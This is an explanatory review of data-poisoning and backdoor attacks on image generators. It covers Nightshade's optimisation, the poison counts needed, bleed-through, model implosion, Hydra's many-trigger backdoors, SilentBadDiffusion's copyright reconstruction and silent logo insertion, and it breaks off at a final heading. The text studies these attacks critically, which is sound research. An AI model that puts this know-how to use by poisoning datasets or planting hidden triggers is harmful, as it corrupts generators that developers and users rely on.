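Shan and colleagues measured this concept sparsity in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million image–caption pairs that developers often use to train open generators. They treated each noun in the captions as a concept and calculated its word frequency, the share of captions that contain it. Over 92% of concepts appeared in fewer than 0.04% of captions, or 240,000 images. Even "dog" appeared in only about 0.1%.

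Word frequency undercounts the clean data an attacker has to overcome, because pictures captioned "puppy" or "hound" also teach a generator what dogs look like. Semantic frequency includes those pictures. To calculate it, the researchers passed every concept through CLIP's text encoder and treated two concepts as related if their embeddings were less than 4.8 apart, a cutoff they based on the distances between synonyms. More than 92% of concepts still had a semantic frequency below 0.2%.

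| Concept | Word frequency | Images | Semantic frequency | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| portrait | 0.17% | 1.0 million | 3.28% | 19.7 million |
| night | 0.22% | 1.3 million | 1.69% | 10.1 million |
| dragon | 0.049% | 290,000 | 0.104% | 620,000 |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 240,000 | 0.047% | 280,000 |
| alien | 0.0087% | 52,000 | 0.012% | 72,000 |

"Portrait" appears in fewer captions than "night" but has about twice as much related data, so it should be harder to poison. Shan and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by attacking 15 objects of varying frequency. The less frequent objects were easier to poison, and semantic frequency predicted the difficulty better than word frequency.

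### Pairing captions with the wrong pictures

The researchers began with a simple dirty-label attack. To make a generator draw cats for "dog", the attacker collects captions that mention dogs but not cats, and pairs them with pictures that show cats but no dogs. The tests covered 121 concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles).

One of the attacked models was a latent diffusion model that the researchers trained from scratch on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, with an average of about 2,260 clean samples related to each concept. The attack succeeded 77% of the time with 500 mismatched pairs and 92% of the time with 1,000. The 500 pairs made up only about 18% of the samples related to the concept, so the poison did not have to outnumber the clean data.

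The researchers asked the poisoned model for pictures of the poisoned concept and used a CLIP classifier to sort the results into the 91 objects or 30 styles. The attack succeeded if CLIP chose anything other than the poisoned concept. In an attack meant to turn dogs into cats, a misshapen dog that CLIP labelled a horse counted as much as a perfect cat. With clean models, CLIP chose something other than the requested concept less than 8% of the time. Human viewers judged the attack slightly more successful than CLIP did, at 82% and 98%.

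Shan and colleagues also attacked three pretrained generators, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, by adding poison to the data used to train them further. These models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related samples. Even so, 750 mismatched pairs gave a success rate of 85%, and 1,000 raised it above 90%. Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style affects the whole picture while an object fills only part of it.

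### How Nightshade gets more from each image

Nightshade needs fewer images than this simple attack and hides the mismatch between picture and caption.

The attacker starts with real captioned photographs and uses a text encoder to choose ones whose captions are among the closest to the word "dog". This matters because a caption about a dog and two children beside a fountain spreads the effect of a training step over several words.

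The attacker also needs pictures of the destination concept, here cats. Nightshade generates them with an open image generator and a plain prompt such as "a photo of a cat". The resulting pictures are typical and fairly uniform, whereas photographs of cats from the web vary in pose, lighting and background.

Each dog photograph then has to take on the features of one of these cats while still looking like a dog. For a photograph x and a cat picture x_a, the attacker searches for a small change δ that minimises:

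$$\lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x_a)\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x)-p,\;0\big)$$

F extracts an image's features, and in a latent diffusion model it is the image compressor. The first term is the squared distance between the features of the altered dog photograph and those of the cat. LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person, and here it compares the altered photograph with the original. Shan and colleagues set its limit, p, at 0.07. The second term is zero unless LPIPS exceeds that limit, when it equals the excess multiplied by α, so an LPIPS value of 0.10 adds a penalty of 0.03α. The search took an average of 94 seconds per image on one graphics card, so 100 images would take about 2.6 hours.

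The denoiser learns from the altered photograph much as it would from a dirty-label pair, so the alteration disguises the poison but probably does not make it more potent. Ding and colleagues found that clean-label poison had to cover more concepts than dirty-label poison to do the same general damage to a generator. The focused captions and uniform cat images more likely explain why the attack needs so few images.

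### Why uniform poison outweighs varied clean data

Every training sample pushes the model's weights in some direction. If n samples push with a strength of one each, and the average cosine between the directions of two samples is c, their combined push has a strength of:

$$\sqrt{n+n(n-1)c}$$

Clean pictures of dogs differ greatly, and their captions mention many other things, so c might be only 0.01. A thousand such pictures would have a combined strength of about 105. If the poisoned samples are so alike that c is 0.8, a hundred of them would have a combined strength of about 90, almost as much as the thousand clean pictures. These values of c are invented for illustration.

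Some samples can also affect the model more than others. A model that already draws dogs well changes little when it trains on another ordinary dog picture. An image with cat features and a dog caption produces a larger error, so it changes the model more. Shan and colleagues designed Nightshade to make each poisoned sample influential and the samples consistent with one another.

For large n, the combined push grows almost in proportion to the number of samples, so if the clean data doubles, the attacker should need about twice as much poison. Shan and colleagues tested this by adding more clean data related to the poisoned concept to the training set of the model they trained from scratch. The number of poisoned images needed rose linearly and averaged about 2% of the related clean data. For a concept with 2,260 related samples, that is about 45 images.

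### Results on four generators

Fifty Nightshade images gave success rates of 70% to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84% on all four generators. Shan and colleagues put the number needed at about 100, less than a fifth of what the simple attack required. The attack worked about as well on more complicated prompts, such as those that placed the subject in an unusual setting.

The poison also damaged pictures that still showed the right subject, in one case giving a dog six legs. Viewers considered only 40% of these pictures usable after 25 poisoned images and 20% after 50.

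Changes inside the model fit this account. After Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 200 images, its cross-attention map for "hat" highlighted an area shaped like a banana, the destination concept. Ding and colleagues likewise conclude that one attack teaches a generator one wrong association, while many simultaneous attacks distort its associations much more widely.

An attacker may not know which generator the victim will train, so Shan and colleagues made poison with one of the four models and tested it on the others. With 200 images, at least 72% of the pictures were wrong for every combination of models. A shared compressor may explain some of this transfer. According to Ding and colleagues, the Stable Diffusion 1 models all use the same compressor, the second generation kept the part that encodes images, and Stable Diffusion XL retrained it without changing its design.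 But DeepFloyd works directly on pixels and has no such compressor, so a shared compressor cannot explain the transfer to that model.

In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), who include some of the same researchers, write that clean-label poison made for one model is likely to have little effect on others. They do not test this claim or explain why the earlier results showed transfer. For the four models in the original study, the measured transfer is stronger evidence than this untested claim, but it does not show that the same images would work on a generator with a very different compressor.

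The attack still succeeded 84% of the time after the model was trained on another 200,000 clean samples. Concept sparsity makes this less surprising, because the scarcity of relevant images that helps an attacker corrupt a word also slows the model's recovery. If the clean samples had the same mix of subjects as the original training data, only about 330 of them would have been related to the average poisoned concept.

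### Bleed-through to related words

Shan and colleagues found that poisoning "dog" also affects related concepts, so a user can't reliably avoid the damage by asking for a puppy instead. This effect is called bleed-through. They grouped other concepts by the distance between their text embeddings and that of the poisoned concept, then measured how often the generator failed to draw them.

| Distance from poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poisoned images | 200 | 300 |
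|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

A hundred poisoned images therefore spoiled most pictures of the poisoned concept and of about 18 others. For concepts at a distance of more than 9 from the poisoned one, the failure rate was no higher than the clean models' usual rate of up to 8%. With 300 poisoned images, the failure rate rose from 76% to 96% for the closest concepts and more than doubled for those at distances of 6 to 9.

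Bleed-through happens because related words have similar embeddings. Trainers normally keep the text encoder fixed, so the embeddings of "dog" and "puppy" stay similar while the denoiser changes. Once the denoiser has learned to produce cat features for "dog", it tends to produce them for nearby embeddings too. Clean pictures of puppies also pull the output for "dog" back towards dogs, which is why semantic frequency is the better guide to how much poison an attack needs.

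Distance in the text encoder does not fully predict which prompts a poison will affect. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art", the model also failed on prompts for paintings by Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, although the prompts did not mention fantasy. Prompts for the style of Van Gogh still worked. By poisoning a genre, an artist who wants to protect a style might also affect prompts that name the genre's artists. This spread gives the attacker less control over side effects, because an attack that makes prompts for dogs produce cats may do the same to prompts for a husky or a wolf.

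### A hundred images out of how many?

The claim that about a hundred images can corrupt a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL refers to further training of the finished model. Shan and colleagues trained it on 100,000 clean samples with the poison mixed in. The original training data, more than 600 million images, did not include the poison. The table compares 100 poisoned images with different amounts of clean data. The row for related samples in the update is an estimate that assumes the update had the same mix of subjects as the original data.

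| Clean data | Number of samples | 100 poisoned images as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| From-scratch model, all data | 1 million | 0.01% |
| From-scratch model, related to the concept | 2,260 | 4.4% |
| Update of a pretrained model, all data | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Update of a pretrained model, related to the concept | about 160 | about 60% |
| Original training and update, all data | about 600 million | 0.000017% |
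| Original training, related to the concept | 986,000 | 0.01% |

The researchers tested a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Their result supports the claim that an attacker who gets a hundred images into a modest update can corrupt a concept the model had already learned from nearly a million images. It is striking that the earlier training did not protect the model. But the update contained only about 160 related clean images, and the model saw the poison after nearly all its other training data.

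A hundred poisoned images make up 0.000017% of the data if the 600 million images from the original training are included, but none of these experiments tested an attack on that training. Poisoned images scattered among the 600 million would have to outweigh the influence of related clean pictures throughout training, and the experiments don't show that a hundred could.

Under the 2% rule, such an attack might need roughly 20,000 poisoned images for the average concept in the study (2% of 986,000), about 1,400 for "alien" and nearly 400,000 for "portrait". These estimates could be far off, because they extend a relationship from a model trained on about a million pairs to a dataset hundreds of times as large. They do suggest that a hundred images is unlikely to be enough for most common words.

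The model trained from scratch is the best direct evidence about original training, because its poison and clean data were mixed from the start. 100 poison images, or 0.01% of its data, were enough for a strong attack. But it was trained on only a million pairs, and the average concept in the larger models' training data had about 436 times as much related data.

Most later work also focuses on updates. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studies attacks on a later stage of training, says that existing poisoning attacks on text-to-image models are mostly limited to supervised fine-tuning. An attacker might need fewer images at that stage but have more trouble getting them accepted, because developers may choose images for fine-tuning more carefully than those for original training.

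### Later tests

The dirty-label result has held up on newer models. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned generators on 12,500 captioned pictures, with 125 mismatched pairs for each of 25 concepts. When prompted for a poisoned concept, Stable Diffusion 2.1 left it out of 85% of its pictures, Stable Diffusion XL left it out of 93%, and FLUX, a newer transformer-based generator, left it out of 100%. A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 left the concept out about 9% of the time. In tests with other picture collections and captions, the rate for the poisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1 ranged from 83% to 92%.

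Each concept's poisoned pairs made up 1% of this training set, but the poison for all 25 concepts made up 25%. Damage from the other 24 attacks could have contributed to each concept's failure rate. The researchers also generated only ten pictures per concept, so the average over the 25 concepts is more informative than any single result.

A comparison with the earlier dirty-label test suggests that the number of poisoned images needed depends on the size of the update. Shan and colleagues needed 750 mismatched pairs in an update of 100,000 for a success rate of 85%. Wu and colleagues got the same success rate on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 125 pairs in an update of 12,500. The counts differ by a factor of six, but the poisoned shares of the updates are close, at 0.75% and 1%. If the same holds for Nightshade, an attacker would need about 1,000 images in an update of a million and 10,000 in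 one of 10 million. This comparison is rough because the tests differed in training and in the number of concepts attacked.

Wu and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs. Each of the 25 concepts had 500 poisoned images, altered so that an automatic captioner would write the wrong caption. The model failed on 97% of prompts for those concepts. This confirms that poison can work from the start of training, but the dataset was again small, and the attack used five times as many images per concept as the roughly 100 in Nightshade's main result.

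These confirmations come from the University of Chicago group that created Nightshade. The group has also released it as software for artists. The University of Cambridge (2025) reported almost nine million downloads of Nightshade and its sister tool Glaze, in an article about weaknesses that researchers had found in both. That figure does not show how many altered pictures reached a training set or whether they changed any commercial generator.

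An independent test of Nightshade did not reproduce the effect. In *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training*, Januseva and Zarina (2025) applied it to 20 previously unpublished digital portraits that one of them had drawn. They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to imitate the portraits with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small part of the model. The word Nightshade had selected to poison, "character", appeared in every caption and test prompt.

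The model still drew characters. In a survey, 71 people rated their similarity to the artist's drawings at 47% on average with Nightshade and 58% without protection. Two automatic measures showed no loss of similarity. Januseva and Zarina conclude that the treatment slightly impaired the imitation but did not poison the concept, most likely because their experiment differed from those of Nightshade's developers.

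Every training image in this test was poisoned, so dilution by clean images cannot explain the failure. The small number of images might explain it, since most of the original tests used more than 20. The captions also listed hair, clothing and facial expressions, which would have spread the effect over many words instead of concentrating it on "character". The result is weak evidence against Nightshade's effect on a large update, but it counts against relying on the tool when somebody copies an artist's style from a few pictures.

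## Why does poisoning many concepts break the whole generator?

Two Nightshade attacks can work on the same generator without interfering with each other. Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog" with cats and "fantasy art" with impressionism, using 100 images for each. A prompt that mentioned both produced a cat in an impressionist-like style. But after hundreds of simultaneous attacks, the generator also failed on words that nobody had attacked.

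To measure this implosion, they updated Stable Diffusion XL with 100 poisoned images for each of 100, 250 or 500 randomly chosen nouns. They then generated 20,000 pictures from COCO prompts and scored them in two ways. The alignment score is CLIP's similarity between a picture and its prompt. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the whole set of generated pictures with real ones. A separate network extracts features from both sets, and the score depends on the features' means μ and covariances Σ:

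$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_g-\mu_r\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for generated and real. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, so lower is better.

| Model | Alignment | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Stable Diffusion XL | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 concepts poisoned | 0.27 | 28.5 |
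| 250 concepts poisoned | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 concepts poisoned | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| AttnGAN, a generator from 2017 | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | 0.20 | 49.4 |

Noise already scores 0.20 for alignment, so the model with 250 poisoned concepts had lost about 70% of its lead over noise. These averages can include prompts about attacked words. For unattacked words, Shan and colleagues show example pictures for "a person", "a painting" and "seashell". These pictures were noticeably worse at 250 poisoned concepts and looked like noise at 500 to 1,000. The model they trained from scratch needed 500 poisoned concepts for similar damage.

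### A little poison per word, a lot in total

Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each takes 25,000 images. Shan and colleagues report that the update included 100,000 clean samples in one place and 50,000 in another, so the poison made up either 20% or 33% of the data.

Ding and colleagues used less poison per concept, updating Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 samples that included 40 poisoned images for each of up to 500 common nouns. Each concept's poison was 0.08% of the data, but 500 concepts brought the total to 20,000 images, or 40%. A single attacker would struggle to supply that much, but many people poisoning different words could do it together if all their images reached the same update. If the damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, even the 8% in their smallest many-concept test would mean 800,000 poisoned images in an update of 10 million.

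### Alignment Difficulty

Ding and colleagues explain the collapse by treating cross-attention training as matching two graphs. The points are text embeddings in one graph and image embeddings in the other, and the links represent how similar two points are. The model has to match every text point to the right image point, using the captioned training images as examples.

Alignment Difficulty (AD) estimates how hard a training set makes this task. For N pairs of an image x_i and a caption y_i, it is:

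$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i D(x_i,y_i)+\frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\left|D_{\mathrm{img}}(x_i,x_k)-D_{\mathrm{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\right|$$

The first sum, the feature part, measures how far each image is from its own caption. The second, the structure part, compares the distance between two images with the distance between their captions. It grows when similar captions have dissimilar images, or the reverse. Ding and colleagues calculated the distances from CLIP embeddings, scaled them from 0 to 1, and set α to 0.8.

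Suppose a dataset has five pictures each of dogs, cars, hats and boats, and that distances are 0 within a concept and 1 between concepts. A picture's distance from its caption is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. AD is zero when all the captions are correct.

Now replace one of the pictures captioned "dog" with a car. One pair in 20 is wrong, so the feature part is 0.05. The new picture shares a caption with four dogs it does not resemble, and it resembles five cars with different captions. That makes nine conflicts, which the formula counts in both directions, so the structure part is 18/400, or 0.045. AD is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.045 = 0.049. Continuing round the circle, with a hat under "car", a boat under "hat" and a dog under "boat", gives:

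| Poisoned concepts | Feature part | Structure part | AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.097 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.192 |

Ding and colleagues prove a general version of this under the same simplified distances. If each concept has n pairs and the attacker replaces m of them in each of C concepts, with a different destination concept for each, then:

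$$\mathrm{AD}\ge C\,m\left[\frac{\alpha}{N}+\frac{4(1-\alpha)(n-m)}{N^2}\right]$$

By the theorem, some choice of poison makes AD rise with the number of poisoned concepts. The amount of poison per concept is fixed, so the total rises too. In the example, captioning four cars "dog" and leaving the other captions correct gives an AD of 0.184, almost as high as the 0.192 for four poisoned concepts. AD therefore depends much more on how many pairs are wrong than on how many words they affect.

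### From difficulty to collapse

Ding and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that high AD leads to implosion. They argue that once enough concepts are entangled, no practical model has the capacity to learn all the associations. The model then maps a word to a weighted average of the images connected with it, and an average of a bird, a chandelier and a boat may not look like anything. The theory gives no threshold at which this should happen.

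The argument depends on the generator having limited capacity. Given the prompt "bird", a generator that fitted the contradictory data perfectly would sometimes draw a bird and sometimes a chandelier, rather than a blend of the two.

The test of the link between AD and damage used five pictures from each model for each of 1,000 concepts, half of which were never candidates for poisoning. A picture counted as accurate if its CLIP similarity to the prompt was above a threshold that 90% of the clean model's pictures passed. The table shows accuracy on unpoisoned concepts for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

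| Poisoned concepts | Poisoned images (rate) | Dirty-label: AD | Accuracy | Clean-label: AD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.441 | 90.0% | 0.441 | 90.0% |
| 100 | 4,000 (8%) | 0.470 | 65.6% | 0.446 | 71.7% |
| 250 | 10,000 (20%) | 0.515 | 43.5% | 0.453 | 62.5% |
| 500 | 20,000 (40%) | 0.592 | 34.0% | 0.465 | 54.8% |

When dirty-label poison targeted 500 concepts, accuracy on the attacked words was 37.4%, about the same as on the others. Forty images per word were apparently too few to give any one word a clear new meaning, but all the poison images together damaged the whole model. The damage was much narrower when Ding and colleagues aimed the poison at a single concept. With 1% of the data poisoned, accuracy fell to 12% for that concept but stayed at 83% for unpoisoned ones.

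In imploded models, the cross-attention map for a word usually looked like scattered noise. In prompts with two objects, such as a dog wearing a hat, the maps for both words were nearly the same. Poisoning less common nouns made little difference to the damage elsewhere.

### How well does AD explain the damage?

Within each column of the table, accuracy falls as AD rises, but almost any theory would predict that pattern as poison increases. The structure part of AD, which is meant to capture entanglement, fell slightly as more concepts were poisoned, from 0.149 to 0.144 with dirty-label poison. The whole increase in AD therefore came from the feature part, which measures the average mismatch between pictures and captions.

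AD also fails to rank the two kinds of poison by damage. Clean-label poison in 500 concepts did more damage than dirty-label poison in 100 concepts, despite having a slightly lower AD. This is probably because clean-label images still match their captions in CLIP's embeddings but not in the generator's latents, so an AD calculated with CLIP would miss much of the conflict.

Tests on two other datasets suggest that the variety of poisoned concepts matters as well as the amount of poison. Ding and colleagues updated an ImageNet generator on 5,000 images from 100 classes. Mislabelling ten classes, or 10% of the data, lowered accuracy on unpoisoned classes only from 73.5% to 72.4%. A similar share of dirty-label poison spread over 100 concepts had lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's accuracy by about 24 percentage points. When all 100 classes were mislabelled, the ImageNet model's accuracy on unpoisoned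 classes fell to 19%, but that update contained no correct captions.

On CIFAR-10, a generator trained from scratch did not implode even when eight of its ten classes were poisoned with 24,000 mislabelled images, about 32% of the data. It still drew the other two classes correctly 87% of the time. Poisoning did lower accuracy on unpoisoned classes, from 96% in a clean model to as little as 62% in poisoned models, but the damage did not grow with the number of poisoned classes. Ding and colleagues suggest that ten one-word captions are simple enough for the model to learn, even with the contradictions. That fits the capacity argument, though these comparisons mix different datasets, models and ways of measuring accuracy.

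### Training from scratch and the image compressor

Implosion also occurs in generators trained from scratch. Ding and colleagues trained such models on 150,000 pairs with dirty-label poison at the same rates. Accuracy on unpoisoned concepts fell from 76% to 64% with 100 poisoned concepts, and to 52% with 500. These models started out weaker than the pretrained ones, and most of the damage appeared by 250 concepts, although AD kept rising.

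Stable Diffusion 2.1 was much more fragile. With 100 poisoned concepts, the share of its pictures that passed an automatic test of visual appeal fell from 95% to 29%, and many were a single block of colour. CLIP still rated 85% of the pictures as accurate, so a score of similarity between picture and prompt can miss this kind of failure when used alone.

Ding and colleagues suspect that the image compressor is responsible. The versions in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL had further training on high-quality images, which may have left them unable to turn an unusual latent into a recognisable picture. They did not test this by swapping compressors, and the results for XL are mixed. XL produced fewer usable pictures than version 1.5 with 100 poisoned concepts (50% against 58%), but slightly more with 500 (38% against 36%).

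### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Further training on clean data only partly repaired an imploded model. Clean-label poisoning of 500 concepts cut Stable Diffusion 1.5's accuracy from 90% to 57%, and accuracy recovered to 70% after 10,000 clean samples and 73% after 30,000. Ding and colleagues conclude that restoring a copy saved before the attack is probably more efficient. This works if the poison arrived in an update, but a trainer whose original dataset contained the poison may have no clean copy to restore.

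### Many backdoors without collapse

In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a way to plant hundreds of backdoors in a generator without breaking it. This suggests that a generator doesn't break simply because it has too many false associations to learn. In their main test, eight simulated attackers modified Stable Diffusion 1.5 in turn, planting 500 backdoors in total. Each backdoor combines a rare trigger word with an ordinary word. For example, "sunglass" produces sunglasses, but adding the trigger produces a sandwich.

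The method, Hydra, selects triggers that disturb other concepts as little as possible and trains on clean and triggered examples together. On LAION prompts, the backdoors worked 95% of the time. The model drew 93% of clean prompts correctly, compared with 96% before the attack, and its FID rose only from 18.7 to 20.1. With EvilEdit, an earlier attack that directly edits the cross-attention weights, the model drew just 19% of clean prompts correctly and its FID rose to 81.

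A large number of false associations is therefore not enough to cause implosion. Wang and colleagues attribute implosion to conflicts in the representation that all concepts share, where training pulls one word towards incompatible pictures and the attention for different words overlaps. Nightshade creates such a conflict because "dog" appears with both real dogs and cat features, whereas Hydra's triggers let the ordinary word keep its meaning. Wang and colleagues did not calculate AD for Hydra's training data, but it might still be high, since a picture of a sandwich does not match a caption about sunglasses whether or not the caption contains a rare word.

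A trigger alone does not prevent the conflict. With only 50 backdoors, replacing the selected triggers with random ones lowered human-judged accuracy on clean prompts from 98% to 45%. With the selected triggers but ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 83%.

Hydra's attackers control the training and change both the text encoder and the denoiser. The experiment shows that a generator can hold 500 extra associations when someone arranges them carefully. Independent attackers who only add poisoned images can't coordinate this way, so their attacks are more likely to interfere with each other.

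## Can poison make a generator produce copied, unsafe or branded images?

An attacker who wants a generator to produce copied works, logos or hateful images has a reason to preserve its picture quality. If the pictures become noticeably worse, people may stop using the generator before they see the planted content. In nearly all tests of such attacks, researchers further train an existing generator on a small dataset, often with a far higher share of poison than anyone could get into a web-scale collection.

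### Taking a protected picture apart

A company can try to avoid copying copyrighted works by leaving them out of its training data. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) got around this precaution in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*. Their attack, SilentBadDiffusion, spreads the parts of a copyrighted picture over many new pictures, none of which looks much like the original. They imagine an attacker who owns the copyright and wants evidence to sue the company that trained the generator.

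Suppose the protected picture shows a cartoon caterpillar with a red antenna, yellow ring markings and a teardrop-shaped tail. The attacker uses AI models to list these parts, cut each one out, write a new caption that mentions it, and paint a new scene around it. One poisoned picture might show an unrelated creature with the same antenna, and another might show a different creature with the same tail. Because the captions are accurate, training teaches the generator to link each phrase to the matching part of the protected picture. A prompt that lists all the phrases can then lead the generator to recombine the parts. The protected pictures in the study had nearly five parts each on average.

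Wang and colleagues counted a generated picture as a copy if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's was above 0.5. The embeddings came from SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images. The attacker also uses SSCD to find and replace any poisoned picture that is too similar to the original. In a test with Pokémon pictures, the closest poisoned picture had an average similarity of 0.44 to the original, while the closest clean picture had 0.49. A successful copy may therefore be only slightly closer to the original than pictures already in the clean data.

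The cutoff is not a legal test either. Wang and colleagues applied SSCD to a pair of images from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The similarity was 0.47, too low to count as a copy, yet they take it as support for their cutoff.

### How many copies the poison produces

In their larger tests, the researchers attacked 20 pictures made with the image generator Midjourney, one at a time. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on poisoned and clean pictures for 100 passes, then generated 100 pictures with the prompt that lists the parts.

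| Clean pictures | Poisoned pictures (rate) | Copies among generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 118 (2.34%) | 25.2% |
| 10,000 | 118 (1.19%) | 15.7% |
| 30,000 | 118 (0.40%) | 4.6% |
| 60,000 | 118 (0.20%) | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 59 (0.60%) | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 36 (0.36%) | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 6 (0.06%) | 0.0% |

In this attack, the poison rate appears to matter more than the number of poisoned pictures. The generator produced only slightly more copies with 118 poisoned pictures among 30,000 clean ones than with 36 among 10,000, a similar rate. The same 118 pictures were more than three times as effective among only 10,000 clean ones. If the attack also needed a rate of 0.2% on a web-scale dataset of 600 million images, the attacker would have to supply 1.2 million pictures.

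At the paper's headline poisoning rate of 0.2%, only about one picture in 100 was a copy. That could be enough for the imagined lawsuit, because the attacker can generate hundreds of pictures and keep the copies. Ordinary users would rarely see a copy, since they are unlikely to type a prompt that lists all the parts.

The attacker doesn't need to control training but has to supply both the pictures and their captions. Wang and colleagues suggest buying expired web domains but acknowledge that changing the captions is harder.

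### Why stronger models were easier to attack

To copy the caterpillar, a generator has to memorize what each phrase looks like and combine all the parts in one picture. Wang and colleagues therefore expected better generators to be more vulnerable. They tested five versions of Stable Diffusion at a poison rate of 10%. For the Midjourney pictures, the share of copies rose from 18% with version 1.1 to 33%, 45% and 48% with versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. It was 45% with version 1.5, which an independent benchmark had rated slightly below version 1.4.

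Another experiment supports the explanation. The researchers took apart other, unprotected pictures in the same way and added training examples made from them, to teach the generator how such parts fit together. With examples from four pictures, the share of copies of Midjourney works rose from 48% to 70%. With examples from six, the share for Pokémon pictures rose from 33% to 66%.

The five versions share one design and differ mainly in how long they were trained, so the results are evidence that more training makes a generator easier to attack in this way. They do not show that newer designs are more vulnerable.

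### Copying pictures from the training data

SilentBadDiffusion makes a generator copy a picture that was never in its training data. Generators also sometimes reproduce their own training images, and poison can make this worse. *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) pasted a patch on pictures of various subjects in a ten-class subset of ImageNet, gave the patched pictures the caption of one chosen class, and trained Stable Diffusion on the result.

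When Pan and colleagues put the patch on training images that had near-duplicates in the data, instead of on random ones, the generated pictures resembled training images much more closely. Among the 200 closest matches, SSCD similarities rose from below 0.3 to significantly higher values. Because both models were poisoned, the comparison shows that poisoning duplicated images leads to more copying than poisoning random ones, but not that poisoning in general makes a generator copy more.

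With 10% of the data poisoned, the patch also appeared in 73% of the pictures generated for the chosen class, garbage trucks. If the ten classes were equally large, about half of the training pictures with that caption had the patch. Of the generated pictures, 19% showed an actual garbage truck with the patch, although no picture of an actual garbage truck in the training data had one. A generator can therefore add a repeated pattern to subjects that never appeared with it in training.

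### A logo without a trigger word

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) first trained Stable Diffusion XL on pictures that all contained the same toy, in different places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The trained model put the toy in every example picture, even for a prompt about a campfire. This is probably because no word in the captions predicts the toy, so the generator can reduce its training error only by expecting the toy whatever the prompt says. An advertiser could exploit this tendency.

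The attack adds a logo to existing pictures. A program makes small changes to a picture until the logo begins to appear, which shows where it would look natural, such as on a backpack. The program then redraws only that area, in the picture's own style, and leaves the caption unchanged. The attacker publishes the pictures as a free dataset and needs no access to the models that other people train on it.

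Jang and colleagues tested eight invented logos on a set of 3,000 Midjourney pictures. They also tried two versions with a trigger. In one, the captions of poisoned pictures included the common phrase "4K, high quality". In the other, the logo appeared only in pictures of backpacks. The table shows how often an automatic detector found the logo in new pictures.

| Poisoned pictures (rate) | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
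|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (1%) | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 150 (5%) | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 300 (10%) | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 750 (25%) | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 1,500 (50%) | 25.6% | – | – |
| 3,000 (100%) | 45.0% | – | – |

Without a trigger, poisoning a quarter of the data put the logo in less than an eighth of the generated pictures. Poisoning 1% would probably have had almost no visible effect. With a trigger, 150 poisoned pictures worked as well as 3,000 without one, because clean pictures with other captions no longer weakened the poison's effect. The advertiser loses little by using a trigger, since many people type phrases such as "high quality" anyway.

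The attack also worked on a set of 78 tarot cards, which people might use to teach a generator one artistic style. The logo appeared in 14% of new pictures when a quarter of the cards were poisoned and in 40% when all of them were. FLUX produced the logo in 24% of pictures after training on the fully poisoned Midjourney set. These figures may be somewhat too high, because human viewers confirmed only about 85% of the logos the detector found.

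A logo can also pass from one generator to another. Jang and colleagues used pictures from a poisoned model to train a second model, which then also put the logo in its pictures. If half of the first model's pictures contain the logo, training on them is much like training on a dataset with a poison rate of 50%.

### Why Nightshade cannot place a logo

An advertiser who poisons a generator wants it to keep the subject of a prompt and add a detail. For example, a prompt for a dog would still produce a dog in the requested setting, but with a logo on its collar. Nightshade is poorly suited to this because it makes the generator replace the subject. It also targets particular words, and poisoning hundreds of them could ruin the generator.

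Jang and colleagues go further in their criticism, reporting that this kind of poison makes a generator reproduce one fixed picture regardless of the rest of the prompt, and that varying the target pictures weakens the attack or spoils the images. This conflicts with the original Nightshade study, in which the attack also worked on prompts that placed the subject in unusual settings. The criticism may apply to the version that Jang and colleagues tested, but in either case replacing a subject is different from adding a detail.

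### Hidden logos in edited pictures and shared plug-ins

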